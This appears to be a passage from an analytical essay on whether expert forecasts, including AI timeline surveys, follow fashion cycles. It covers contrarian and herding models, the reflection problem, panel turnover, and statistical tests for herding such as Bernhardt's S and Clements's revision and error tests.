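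These incentives also depend on someone eventually finding out who was right, which may take decades for a machine expected in 2045. But conference organisers and journalists can reward a striking forecast on the day it appears. An expert who seeks that attention has a reason to disagree with the popular view and may never face consequences for being wrong.

Contests and publicity don't produce cycles in these models. If too many forecasters predict dates in the 2050s, some gain by moving back, and the forecasts settle into a stable spread.

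### Standing apart from other people

In economic models of fashion, people instead care who else has made the same choice, and a choice loses its appeal when the wrong people copy it. Karni and Schmeidler's *Fixed Preferences and Changing Tastes* (1990) describes two social classes, one that wants to match the other and one that wants to avoid being matched. Fashions can then keep changing even though nobody's underlying preferences do. In Matsuyama's 1992 model, some people like to conform and others like to differ. The nonconformists can keep moving to new choices as the conformists catch up with them.

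A seller can also drive the process. Pesendorfer, in *Design Innovation and Fashion Cycles*, modelled a single designer whose clothes help people signal their status when they look for a partner. A new design is expensive at first, but its price falls and more people buy it until it no longer distinguishes anyone. The designer can then profit from launching another. Technology forecasting has no single designer, but a consultancy that sells clients a distinctive outlook might have a similar reason to replace it once those clients' competitors share it.

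The best-known attempts to apply this idea to opinions are two essays by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger. In *Intellectual Hipsters and Meta-Contrarianism* (2010), he observes that the newly rich show off their money, while people from old wealthy families often don't because nobody would mistake them for the poor. He suggests that opinions can work the same way. Some people reject a common view to look cleverer than the uneducated, and others then reject the contrarian view to look cleverer than the contrarians. This second group may end up close to the original view, but with better arguments. One of his examples runs from not caring about Africa, to supporting aid for Africa, to opposing that aid.

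In *Right Is the New Left* (2014), Alexander imagines a ladder of groups, each trying to resemble the group above it and to differ from the group below. A style that starts at the top spreads down, and the top group drops it once the others have adopted it. He suggests that right-wing ideas were gaining appeal among some young intellectuals in the same way, because left-wing ideas had become ordinary in their circles.

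Both essays are conjecture. They offer examples and an appealing mechanism, but no measurements of who changed their minds or why. Evidence could produce the same sequence of views. A person might support aid after learning about poverty, then oppose a particular programme after reading that it had failed. The first essay also mostly describes different people holding different views at the same time, rather than a cycle. A cycle requires people lower down to keep adopting the views of those above them, and those above to keep abandoning those views.

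The conjecture could be tested. If experts leave a view to protect their status, their decision should depend on who joins it as well as how many do. A specialist who wants to be distinct from amateurs should be more likely to drop a forecast after it becomes popular with amateurs than after it gains the same number of specialists. If specialists leave at the same rate in both cases, a desire to be distinct from amateurs is probably not the reason.

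### Why a wish to differ is not enough

Suppose most people in a group dislike being in the majority, and everyone can see the current split. As soon as one side gets larger, some of its members switch, and the two sides become roughly equal again. The group therefore stays mixed, and no trend lasts.

*The Hipster Effect* (Touboul, 2014) shows how a delay can change this. In its model, each person holds one of two positions and switches at random moments. Conformists are more likely to switch when they are in the minority, and contrarians when they are in the majority. If contrarians outnumber conformists and everyone sees the current split, the group stays mixed, as in the simple case. But if people see the split after a long enough delay, the contrarians all switch together. Each reacts to an old majority without realising that the others are doing the same, and together they create a new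 majority that they will later leave.

Suppose every expert says that a technology will come either early or late, and each opposes the majority view of two years ago. The majority said "early" in years 1 and 2. In year 3, everyone opposes the year 1 view and says "late". In year 4, they oppose the year 2 view and say "late" again. In year 5, they oppose the year 3 view and return to "early". This pattern of two "early" years followed by two "late" years repeats every four years, even though there is no news about the technology and no expert wants to agree with the others.

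A cycle can occur even if not every expert is a contrarian. If 60 of 100 experts are contrarians and the other 40 follow evidence that favours "early", support for "early" swings between 100% and 40%, still on a four-year cycle. But if 60 follow the evidence and only 40 are contrarians, "early" always has a majority, so the contrarians say "late" every year and there is no cycle.

In Touboul's basic model, a delay can start a cycle only if contrarians are also a majority and their choices aren't too random. In one of his examples, where two-thirds of the group are contrarians, the delay has to exceed about 0.6 of the average time between one person's switches when neither side leads. His equations imply that a full cycle at that threshold lasts about three times as long as the delay. He also found that the cycle can disappear when delays vary too much from person to person, because people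 then react at different times. An annual survey that a whole field reads in the same week would therefore be more likely to produce a cycle than gossip that reaches people at different times.

This makes delayed news a poor explanation for very slow waves of opinion. Experts can usually find out within a year or two what their colleagues think, which in a model like this would give cycles of a few years. It is also hard to see why most experts would be contrarians. Touboul found that cycles can occur even when everyone has up-to-date information, if contrarians react strongly to conformists and conformists are willing to follow contrarians. This may suit expert opinion better, and it is close to Matsuyama's account of leaders and followers. The lag comes from the time followers need to change, which could be many years for a scientist who has to retrain, find money and build a laboratory.

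Heinsalu (2019) showed in *Herding driven by the desire to differ* that wanting to differ can make people copy one another more. The model resembles the informational cascade model, except that each person also loses something by making the same choice as earlier people.

Suppose research directors are again deciding whether to back a new design. One director in ten has strong evidence, which is right 80% of the time, and the others have weak evidence, which is right 70% of the time. The first director follows her evidence and backs the design. The second has weak evidence against it. Given the first director's choice and his own evidence, the design has a 51% chance of being good, so he backs it too if he cares only about being right. The third director knows that he might have backed the design against his own evidence, so she learns little from his agreement. If she has strong evidence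 against the design, she rejects it.

Now suppose that directors gain 1 point for being right and lose 0.1 points for making the same choice as everyone before them. If the second director has weak evidence against the design, he now rejects it, because a 51% chance that it is good is no longer enough. If he backs it, his own evidence must have been favourable, so the third director learns more from his agreement. Even with strong evidence against the design, she puts the chance that it is good at 60%, which is high enough to outweigh the penalty for conforming. She therefore backs it whatever her evidence shows, and so does everyone after her. The first two directors agree 59% of the time, so the third ignores her own evidence in 59% of cases, whereas she would never do so if directors had no wish to differ.

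Heinsalu's example has a larger rise, from 0 to about 98%, but its numbers do not satisfy the paper's conditions. The first person in it is right almost 99% of the time, so a modest wish to differ would not persuade someone with weak evidence to go against her. The argument still holds for other numbers, as the example of the directors shows. But Heinsalu notes that in earlier work a wish to differ reduced herding in the long run, and that a very strong one makes people alternate between the two choices regardless of their evidence. The effect of a wish to differ therefore depends on how strong it is and on what people can infer from one another's choices.

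### When expert opinion could cycle

A fashion cycle in expert opinion needs four conditions: experts can see which views are popular, they gain something by differing from them, they or their followers react after a delay, and outcomes give them little feedback. These conditions make a cycle possible but don't guarantee one. Experts who reject the popular view must also be numerous or influential enough to change which view the majority holds.

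An expert can have good reasons to leave a popular view, so each condition needs checking against a case that should not count as fashion. Suppose a materials scientist agrees with most of her field that a cheap new battery will be on sale by 2032. The best argument for that date is that test batteries have lasted longer every year. Then another laboratory shows that most of the apparent improvement came from a testing error, and she changes her forecast to 2040.

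Experts can deliberately avoid the majority view only if they know what it is. The battery scientist knew that 2032 was popular, but its popularity did not affect her decision, because she would have changed her forecast even if she had never seen a colleague's. Publishing a field's forecasts only after all experts had submitted theirs would make it harder for popularity to influence them, though they would still talk to one another.

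Experts must also get some reward for differing, such as publicity, a research niche with fewer competitors, or a reputation for independent thought. The scientist may get invitations to speak because she was among the first to abandon 2032. But she could have had the same attention by leaving a year earlier, and she stayed because the argument still looked sound. She would also have left if most of her colleagues had already done so and leaving no longer set her apart. Someone who leaves to be different has much less reason to do so once many others have left.

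When people who want to differ from others react without delay, they usually settle into a stable mixture of views. A cycle occurs when they react to a view's popularity only after it has built up, and so carry the field too far the other way. The scientist may take several months to check the new result, but that delay doesn't make her misjudge what her colleagues think. She would differ most clearly from a contrarian if 2040 later became the popular date, because the contrarian would then have a reason to leave it, whereas she would need another result.

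Weak feedback allows these cycles to continue. If a technology succeeds or fails every year, experts who choose forecast dates to look original soon build up bad records, and enough of their colleagues follow the evidence to keep the majority view stable. The final outcome for a battery due in 2032 or 2040 is years away, but testing the arguments behind the forecast gives scientists useful feedback much sooner, even though it cannot settle the date. Fields that regularly run such tests should therefore be less prone to fashion than fields that can only wait for the outcome.

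When the best argument for 2032 fails, the scientist should base her revision on the strength of the remaining arguments, because 2032 could still be right. If those arguments support 2040 but she announces 2055 to make her break with the field more striking, the first eight years of the change reflect evidence and the other fifteen reflect anti-herding. A colleague might have known about the testing mistake for three years and mentioned it only once 2032 had become a common forecast. His argument would be as good as hers, but fashion would help explain its timing.

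## Other causes of swings in expert opinion

Even in a field that meets all four conditions for a fashion cycle, a view may gain and then lose support for other reasons. Good news about the technology may give way to bad news. Experts may all respond to the same result, or overreact to it and later correct themselves. Survey organisers may change whom they ask or what they ask. Chance can also produce a swing. Several of these causes could produce the curve in Gartner's hype cycle, a chart on which expectations for a technology rise sharply and then fall, so nobody can identify a fashion from the shape of a curve.

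### Mixed news

Suppose an engineer gives a new reactor design a 50% chance of working by 2040. A test that is right 70% of the time goes well, so she raises her estimate to 70%. If a second, equally reliable test goes badly, the two results cancel and she returns to 50%. She made no mistake at either step, though someone who saw only her forecasts might think she had got carried away. After the first good result, there is a 42% chance that the second will be bad, so such a return isn't unusual.

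If she uses evidence well, she can't predict which way her next revision will go on average. A second good result, with a probability of 58%, would raise her estimate by about 14.5 points, while a bad one, with a probability of 42%, would lower it by 20 points. The expected change is therefore zero.

Augenblick and Rabin turned this idea into a test for too much movement, which *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) also uses. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability *p*, and uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*). For people who update correctly, average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty. The engineer's first test moves her probability up or down by 0.2, so movement is 0.04, and her uncertainty also falls by 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21. If the second test returns her to 50%, her total movement is 0.08 and her uncertainty has not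 fallen. If both tests agree, her total movement is 0.06 and her uncertainty falls by 0.12. Averaged over all possible results, the two quantities are equal. Augenblick and Rabin's test therefore needs many forecasts, because one expert's swing doesn't prove that she updated incorrectly.

The same news can also move two sensible experts in opposite directions without either being contrarian. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to predict higher scores on AI tests. If a system scores 55%, an expert who expected 40% has reason to expect high-level machine intelligence sooner than she did before, and one who expected 70% has reason to expect it later. An analyst comparing their responses has to measure the news by how much it surprised each of them.

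### Influence or shared news

*Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Engelberg, Manski and Williams, 2009) plots the growth forecasts that members of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters gave before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Nearly all of them lowered their central estimates after the attacks. Each had an obvious reason to do so without looking at anyone else, although the revisions look like herding on a graph.

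The cause of a swing in expert opinion is seldom clear. *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1993) describes the reflection problem, which arises when a researcher tries to infer from a group's behaviour whether the group influences its members. A later lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski, 2006), compares this to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same time. However long they watched, an observer who knew nothing about optics could not tell whether the image moved the person, the person moved the image, or both responded to something else.

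Manski (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, separates three reasons why members of a group behave alike. An expert might forecast an early date because her colleagues have done so (an endogenous interaction). She might do so because of what her colleagues are like, whatever they forecast, for instance if most of them work for start-ups (a contextual interaction). Or she and they might have read the same paper or trained in the same laboratory (correlated effects). A fashion cycle needs endogenous interactions, because only then does persuading one expert help to persuade others.

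The linear model in Manski's 1991 draft, *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, shows why group data may not reveal whether experts influence one another. Applied to forecasts, the model would have each expert's forecast move by *v* years because of the news, plus a share *β* of the group's average move *m*. The average move is then *m* = *βm* + *v*, so *m* = *v*/(1 − *β*). The group moves four years if the news is worth four years and nobody influences anyone, but also if the news is worth two years and *β* is one half. Regressing each expert's forecast on her own group's average across several groups doesn't help. The slope will be 1 whether or not the experts influence one another, because each average is made up of the forecasts it is supposed to explain.

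An analyst can separate influence from its reflection if experts respond to last year's consensus rather than this year's and she knows the delay. *Causal Peer Effect Analysis with Irreversible Decisions* (2025) shows that the order in which people decide is also informative, though the method needs a lot of data. Order alone is weak evidence of influence in a case like the quantum forecasts, where someone who announced a date in June may have copied an April announcement or read the same paper later.

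Another common remedy is to remove the change everyone shared in each period, as *Friends, Key Players and the Adoption and Use of Experience Goods* (2024) does. This works for news that affects everyone equally. But if a result matters more to hardware specialists than to software engineers, the specialists' opinions will still move together after the correction, and they may look as if they are copying one another.

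Many economists explain similar behaviour by individual circumstances, while many sociologists explain it by social influence. Manski suggested in 1991 that this disagreement lasts because data on behaviour cannot readily show either side to be wrong. In 2000 he recommended running experiments and asking people how they think others affect them. Even a good estimate of influence would not show that experts were following fashion, since those who follow better-informed colleagues are learning from them.

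### New people and new questions

Part of the rise in the quantum survey's estimates may have come from its shrinking panel, and Engelberg and colleagues found a similar problem in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. In early 2008, that survey's growth forecast for the current quarter was 0.7%, down from 2.2% three months earlier. Eight of the 50 people behind the new figure had not answered the previous survey, and six who had answered it did not answer this one. The economy was weakening, so much of the drop was probably genuine, but the published figures can't show how much. Between 1992 and 2006, an average of about 34 forecasters answered each survey, and only about 25 of them also answered the one a year later. The effect of newcomers doesn't simply average out, because forecasters who expect more inflation than their colleagues tend to keep doing so. Johnson, Luciani and colleagues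 (2026) warn in *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* that turnover in the European Central Bank's equivalent survey can also create artificial jumps in the combined forecast.

AI forecasts are vulnerable to the same problem because experts disagree so much. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

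An earlier AI survey shows how much the choice of people can matter. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that a new sample of researchers, surveyed in 2019, gave 2060 as the date by which there would be a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence, compared with 2058 for a different sample in 2016. But the combined date from 49 people who answered in both years moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people that change was not statistically significant. The two comparisons also used different questions. The 49 were asked both times about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while the new sample was asked about machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

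Following the same people is the obvious remedy, but it has limits. The Philadelphia Fed, which runs the US survey, considered tracking forecasters who had answered every round from 1999 to 2004 and found none. People who stay may also differ from those who leave. In the panel that *Raking for estimation and inference in panel models with nonignorable attrition* (2025) examines, 904 of 4,207 people dropped out before the second wave, and they differed from the rest in health and other respects. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) followed a small panel on AI in museums. Both of the panel's collection researchers dropped out, one of them strongly resistant to AI, and resistance in the panel then appeared to fall. The same paper warns that yearly interviews may encourage people to tell a tidy story about how their views have changed.

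Changing the question can also move the consensus, as when quantum forecasters switched from RSA to elliptic curves. Sometimes an analyst can at least work out the direction of the effect. The 2016 AI survey asked when various achievements would be feasible, while the 2019 survey asked when someone would have achieved them and made them public, which can't happen before they are feasible. The new wording should therefore have pushed dates later, but the date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. The wording can't explain that change, though the new sample might. Repeating a question removes the doubt about wording. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) repeated a question that its panel had first answered in the summer of 2025.

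### Waves made by chance

Random events can produce surprisingly regular waves. The Soviet statistician Eugen Slutsky showed this in a 1927 Russian paper, published in English as Slutzky (1937), *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes*. He added up the last digits of the winning numbers in a government lottery, ten at a time (the first to the tenth, then the second to the eleventh, and so on). He compared part of the resulting curve with an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877, and the two looked much alike.

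The waves appear because neighbouring sums share nine of their ten digits, so the sum usually changes gradually and a high sum tends to stay high for a while. It can't stay high for long unless more high digits arrive, because each digit drops out after ten steps. When Slutsky summed the sums again and removed the slowest waves, he found six waves in a row of roughly equal length. Such patterns eventually break down, but someone with a short record might never see that happen.

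Barnett (2006), in *Chancing an interpretation*, distinguishes a "real" from a "statistical" reading of this result, and both could apply to expert opinion. For the real reading, suppose experts judge a technology by its last ten years of test results, and much of each year's result is due to luck. Their opinions will then move in waves even if they never hear one another's views, because a run of lucky results will raise their forecasts until those results drop out of the ten-year period. On the statistical reading, opinions may vary at random, and the waves appear only when an analyst plots a five-year moving average.

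A short record can look like a cycle without any summing. If a coin toss decides whether a survey's median goes up or down each year, ten yearly changes have a 41% chance of including two rises followed by two falls.

Careless answers also create false reversals. An expert whose belief stays at 30% may write 35% one year and 28% the next. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), a paper on how language models revise their beliefs, shows that such noise makes a perfectly rational forecaster appear to over-react. If *V* is the variance of the true beliefs and *σ*² the variance of the noise, a regression of each change on the previous report has a slope of −*σ*²/(*V* + *σ*²) instead of zero. If the noise variance is a quarter of the belief variance, the slope is −0.2, so an expert who reports ten points above the average will appear to move two points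 back toward it by the next survey.

Surveying the same people over a quiet period gives some idea of how much their answers change without news. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) surveyed ordinary Americans about the economy in September, October and November 2026. The first interval was fairly quiet, and the second included the midterm elections and a fall in share prices. In a similar survey of experts, noise would move answers in both directions during the quiet interval, while fashion would move them towards a spreading view or away from a common one. However, only 52% of the original 1,999 people returned for the third survey, so changes in who responded could also shift the results.

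### Over-reaction or fashion

Over-reaction is especially easy to mistake for fashion, because both can produce a revision that goes too far and then reverses. The reversal after over-reaction is proportional to the size of the earlier news, whereas the reversal after a fashion is proportional to how popular the view had become, when comparing cases with the same news.

Suppose that experts who over-react move 50% further than the news warrants and later undo the excess. Suppose that in a fashion, by contrast, the consensus gives back one year for every 20% of experts who held the early view. For four technologies, the two explanations predict:

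| Move warranted by the news | Experts holding the early view | Reversal if over-reaction | Reversal if fashion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 40% | 2 years | 2 years |
| 4 years | 80% | 2 years | 4 years |
| 8 years | 40% | 4 years | 2 years |
| 8 years | 80% | 4 years | 4 years |

An analyst with only the first and last technologies could not tell the explanations apart. Such cases are probably the most common, since strong news tends to make a view popular. The analyst also needs views that became popular on modest news or stayed unpopular despite strong news. With enough of them, a regression can estimate both effects at once.

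Even then, a view's popularity may reflect news she has missed. If experts over-react to an impressive result that circulates privately, she will see a view become popular and then reverse with no news on record, and may wrongly call it a fashion. Over-reaction may also not be proportional to news. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* indicates by its title that people tend to infer too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence. Weak news should then produce the largest reversals relative to its size, and strong news should lead to further revisions in the same direction.

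### Applying the predictions to two panels

In the next table, "holding the news fixed" means comparing experts or technologies for which the evidence changed by the same amount, including periods when it did not change.

| Explanation | Revisions with the news held fixed | Later reversal | Private and public forecasts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed news | No extra revision | Only after contrary news | Same | Improves on average |
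| One public signal | No extra revision | Only after contrary news | Same | Improves if the signal is sound, but errors are shared |
| Over-reaction | Too large for the news, whatever colleagues think | In proportion to earlier news | Same | Suffers after news, then recovers |
| New panel members | None by any individual | If the old mix of members returns | Same | Depends on who joins and leaves |
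| New question | None on the old question | If the old question returns | Same | Each question needs its own score |
| Chance | Small and unrelated across experts | Slips disappear by the next survey | No consistent gap | Slips mostly cancel in the average |
| Fashion | Towards a spreading view, then away from a common one | In proportion to earlier popularity | Public forecasts swing more, unless experts believe what they say | No gain from the swing |

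Two hypothetical panels of five experts are each surveyed three times about when a machine will arrive. In both panels, the median forecast goes from 2045 to 2035 and back to 2045.

The first panel has the same members in every survey. In the first survey, they give the dates 2041, 2043, 2045, 2047 and 2049. In the second, each member gives a date ten years earlier, and in the third, each returns to their original date.

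The second panel begins with the same five dates. Then three newcomers replace the three experts with the latest dates, and say 2031, 2033 and 2035. By the third survey, three more people have replaced those newcomers, and they say 2045, 2047 and 2049. The two experts who stay say 2041 and 2043 in every survey.

In the second panel, nobody who stayed revised their forecast, so turnover explains the whole swing in the median. The analyst should still try to reach the people who left, because they may have changed their minds afterwards. She should also ask how the organisers chose the newcomers. If they invited people who forecast early dates because everyone was talking about early dates, fashion affected who joined the panel even though it changed no one's forecast.

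Turnover can't explain the swing in the first panel, but the other explanations remain. If the question stayed the same and there was no relevant news, then mixed news, a public signal and over-reaction can also be ruled out, since each requires news. Random slips would move all five experts in the same direction only one time in sixteen, and ten years is a large slip, so fashion would be a serious possibility.

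Suppose instead that a successful prototype came out before the second survey and justified a forecast four years earlier, and that no bad news followed. The experts moved six years too far. If they had over-reacted and then corrected themselves, the median should have returned to 2041. It went back to 2045, and correcting an over-reaction can't explain why they also gave up the four years that the prototype justified. The other six years could reflect either over-reaction or fashion, because all five experts saw the same prototype and the same popular date. To separate the two, the analyst would need forecasts for another technology with equally good news and a less popular early date.

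## Testing for a pull towards or a push away from the consensus

Most tests for herding come from research on forecasts of company earnings, economic growth and exchange rates, where outcomes soon become known.

A tempting test is whether forecasts are much closer to one another than to the outcome. Guedj and Bouchaud (2005), in *Experts' earning forecasts*, applied it to forecasts of the annual earnings of about 2,800 companies between 1987 and 2004. They divided the typical error of the analysts' average forecast by the typical spread of forecasts around that average. The ratio was about 7 for companies in the EU outside Britain, 10 for large US companies in the S&P index, 20 for British and Japanese companies, and 40 for all the US companies.

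Guedj and Bouchaud conclude that the analysts copied one another. If analysts had reasoned independently, they argue, their forecasts would have differed from each other about as much as from the truth, so the ratio would have been near 1. Gualdi and De Martino (2009), in *How does informational heterogeneity affect the quality of forecasts?*, start from the same expectation. Guedj and Bouchaud consider the objection that competent people with the same information ought to agree, but reject it because the errors were so large. They think the information must have been ambiguous, so analysts who interpreted it for themselves should have reached different conclusions.

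But forecasters can agree closely and still miss by a lot without copying each other, because clear information can leave out what matters most. If a hundred statisticians forecast the roll of a die to minimize expected squared error, they will all say 3.5 and typically miss by about 1.7. Their forecasts have no spread, so the ratio of error to spread is infinite.

Earnings can work the same way. Suppose eleven analysts separately study a company's order book and forecast earnings of about $5 a share, differing by about 10 cents. Then a fire closes the main factory and the company earns $4. The error is ten times the spread, as it was for the S&P companies. In general, let *s* be the spread due to the analysts' separate mistakes, *u* the typical size of shocks none of them foresaw, and *n* the number of analysts. If nobody copies, the ratio of error to spread is √(*u*² + *s*²/*n*)/*s*. Without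 shocks, eleven independent analysts would have a ratio of about 0.3, because averaging removes most of their separate mistakes. Even a ratio of 1 therefore requires some shared error, and copying is only one possible source.

The ratios show that agreement among analysts is weak evidence of accuracy. For S&P companies, the correlation between the analysts' disagreement and the size of their error was 0.46, so more disagreement was some sign of a larger error. But the fitted line still predicted an error when the analysts agreed perfectly.

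### Counting overshoots

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, developed a test that allows for such shocks. It looks at whether each forecast was above or below the earlier consensus, and whether it was above or below the outcome, but ignores how closely forecasters agree.

Suppose an expert makes a forecast *F* when the consensus is *C*, and the outcome turns out to be *A*. If she honestly reports the median of her beliefs, she thinks *A* is as likely to be above *F* as below it. If she has used her information well, this must be true whatever she knew at the time, including *C*. Otherwise she could have improved her forecast by moving it. So her forecasts should be too high half the time and too low half the time, whether they are above or below *C*.

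Suppose the consensus is that next year's best test battery will last 1,000 charging cycles. An engineer's honest estimate is 1,100, with a typical error of 100. If she reports 1,100, she has a 50% chance of overshooting. If she herds towards the consensus and reports 1,050, the chance falls to 31%, and if she anti-herds away from it and reports 1,150, the chance rises to 69%. If her honest estimate is 900, reporting 900, 950 or 850 gives her the same respective chances of undershooting.

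The statistic *S* averages the two cases:

*S* = ½ [P(*F* > *A*, given *F* > *C*) + P(*F* < *A*, given *F* < *C*)]

An *S* below 0.5 suggests herding, one above 0.5 suggests anti-herding, and 0.5 means neither. Suppose an analyst has made 100 forecasts, 50 on each side of the earlier consensus. Of the 50 above it, 32 overshoot the outcome (64%). Of the 50 below it, 28 undershoot (56%). *S* is the average of the two shares, 0.60.

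If forecasts are honest and independent, the standard error of *S* is ¼√(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂), where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of forecasts above and below the consensus. Here it is 0.05, so 0.60 is two standard errors from 0.5, and a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in twenty. Honest forecasts would give 0.5, so a result of 0.60 does not mean that the analyst exaggerated 60% of her forecasts.

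A shared shock makes forecasts too high, or too low, on both sides of the consensus, so it raises one of the two probabilities and lowers the other. *Do German security analysts herd?* (Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues, 2009) contains an extreme example from 1998, when 82.7% of the forecasts in its sample were too high. Forecasts above the consensus overshot 86.0% of the time and those below it undershot only 18.5% of the time, but the average of the two rates was still 0.523.

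Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts anti-herded when forecasting US companies' quarterly earnings. When analysts' private information pointed to one side of the consensus, their forecasts went too far in that direction. The data covered 4,456 companies from 1989 to 2001, according to Naujoks and colleagues. Bernhardt and colleagues say their test still works if analysts share information, if they are all too optimistic or too pessimistic, if an unforeseen shock affects a whole industry, if news arrives between the earlier forecasts and the later ones, or if the earnings figure that researchers record differs from the one analysts had in mind.

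The German analysts also moved their forecasts away from the consensus. Across 77,279 forecasts made for the years 1994 to 2005, *S* was 0.583, and it was above 0.5 in every year. An *S* of 0.583 would result if all the analysts had bell-shaped beliefs and moved each forecast away from the consensus by about a fifth of its typical error. Anti-herding was stronger for companies that more analysts followed, with an *S* of 0.610 where there were more than 45 analysts and 0.564 where there were 20 or fewer. Bernhardt and colleagues had found that it was weaker for such companies in the United States.

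Naujoks and colleagues also found anti-herding in forecasts for companies on the Neuer Markt, a German stock exchange segment for young growth companies, during the dot-com bubble. They say this contradicts the popular opinion that analysts simply followed one another, but *S* cancels out any optimism the analysts shared, wherever it came from. If analysts had become optimistic because others were, and then sincerely reported what they believed, *S* would have been about 0.5. *S* can show that people distort their reports relative to the consensus, but it can't rule out an informational cascade or a fashion that changed what they believed.

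Large shocks also make distortion harder to detect. An engineer who always exaggerates by half her typical error, as in the battery example, has an *S* of 0.69. If results fall short of her honest estimates by twice her typical error on average, *S* drops to 0.53. The low German figure for 1998 may therefore reflect a bad year for earnings rather than more restrained analysts.

*S* can mislead for other reasons too. Naujoks and colleagues warn that it would suggest herding even if analysts merely adjusted slowly from the last reported figure. It may also be biased if forecasts affect the outcome, for example when a technology company times a launch to meet a widely quoted date. *S* also can't identify motive, because an expert who sincerely overrates her own evidence will overshoot in the same way as one who exaggerates to attract attention.

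### Comparing two forecasts by the same person

Other tests follow one person's forecasts of the same event. Gallo, Granger and Jeon, in *Copycats and Common Swings* (2002), tested whether the consensus helps to predict a forecaster's next forecast. Let *F*₁ and *F*₂ be her earlier and later forecasts, and let *C* be the consensus at the time of the earlier one. Leaving out a term for the spread of forecasts, their equation is:

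*F*₂ = *b*₀ + *b*₁*F*₁ + *b*₂*C* + error

If she ignores her colleagues, *b*₂ should be zero. Subtracting *C* from both sides gives:

*F*₂ − *C* = *b*₀ + *b*₁(*F*₁ − *C*) + (*b*₁ + *b*₂ − 1)*C* + error

They took a non-zero *b*₂ as a sign of imitation. They counted imitation as herding only if the last coefficient, *b*₁ + *b*₂ − 1, was also negative. They reported imitation among forecasters of the US economy.

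Clements (2018), in *Do macro-forecasters herd?*, adapted this test and compared it with two simpler ones. A revision test measures whether people who are far from the consensus later move towards it:

*F*₂ − *F*₁ = *d*₀ + *d*₁(*F*₁ − *C*) + error

A negative *d*₁ suggests herding. If *d*₁ is −0.3 and an expert's date is ten years later than the consensus, the expert will move about three years towards it by the next survey.

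An error test does much the same job as *S*, but it uses the size of each gap as well as its direction:

*A* − *F* = *r*₀ + *r*₁(*F* − *C*) + error

If experts herd, their forecasts above the consensus are too low and those below it are too high, so *r*₁ is positive. A negative *r*₁ suggests anti-herding.

Clements also switched to the previous round's consensus, which everyone could have known. Gallo and colleagues had used the consensus from the same round as *F*₁, which nobody can see while answering.

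### How independent forecasters can appear to herd

Clements shows that, even with the right timing, ordinary noise can cause these tests to detect herding or anti-herding among forecasters who ignore each other.

Suppose an expert's honest date is 2040 in two successive surveys, and so is the consensus. She carelessly answers 2044 in the first survey, then 2040 in the second. The revision test counts this as herding because she moved four years towards the consensus. The machine then arrives in 2040. Her first forecast was later than both the consensus and the actual date, so the error test counts it as anti-herding, even though she neither herded nor anti-herded.

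The size of the effect depends on how much of the disagreement is noise. *V* is the variance of the experts' slips, and *G* is the variance of the gap between their honest forecasts and the earlier consensus. If slips are unrelated from one survey to the next, *d*₁ and *r*₁ both equal −*V*/(*V* + *G*). When *V* equals *G*, both slopes are −0.5, which looks like strong herding in one test and strong anti-herding in the other.

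Noise affects the remaining tests too. If every expert's honest forecast equals the consensus, and their slips are as large as the uncertainty about the outcome, *S* is 0.75. In the test from Gallo and colleagues, noise makes *b*₂ positive. Because *F*₁ contains a slip, the consensus helps to predict the expert's next answer even if she has never looked at the consensus.

Clements uses "noise" for any difference between forecasters that does not make their forecasts more accurate. Besides answering carelessly, forecasters may use different models, hold different beliefs about long-run growth, or misjudge how much their own information is worth. Some may prefer to err on the high side because a forecast that is too low would hurt them more.

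Slow updating can also resemble imitation. Suppose each expert follows a technology only through her own imperfect measurements. The consensus averages many people's measurements, so it is usually closer to the truth than any one forecast. An expert who starts at 2050 when the consensus is 2040 will therefore tend to move towards 2040 as her own measurements improve. Something similar happens if experts read all the evidence, but only occasionally. An expert who catches up after ignoring the field for two years will move to where better-informed colleagues already were. The revision test suggests that these experts give the consensus too much weight, when giving it more would improve their forecasts.

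The test is even more misleading if it uses the wrong consensus, the average of the same round as the expert's own forecast. Suppose each forecast contains a private mistake, and these mistakes cancel in the average. An expert's distance from that average is then her private mistake. If new evidence has corrected the mistake by the next survey, her forecast will have moved back by that full distance. In Clements's model *d*₁ is then −1, which looks like complete herding, even though no expert has seen another's forecast or made a careless slip.

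Clements applied the tests to growth and inflation forecasts in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, using the previous round's consensus. About 150 people had made enough forecasts at each range. The percentages below cover both variables and several forecast ranges. For *S*, they are the share of people who scored above 0.5, and for the other tests, they are the share of results that were statistically significant.

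| Test | Sign of herding or imitation | Effect of noise alone | Share of US forecasters with the result that noise predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S* | Below 0.5 | Above 0.5 (anti-herding) | 71–85% |
| Error test | *r*₁ above zero | *r*₁ below zero (anti-herding) | 30–66% |
| Revision test | *d*₁ below zero | *d*₁ below zero (herding) | 34–67% |
| Weight on the consensus | *b*₂ not zero | *b*₂ above zero (imitation) | 20–31%, of either sign |

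About half of these economists appear to herd on the revision test alone, but most appear to anti-herd on *S* alone. Noise would explain both results. So would a forecaster who deliberately exaggerates at first and then retreats as the date approaches, so the pattern does not rule out anti-herding.

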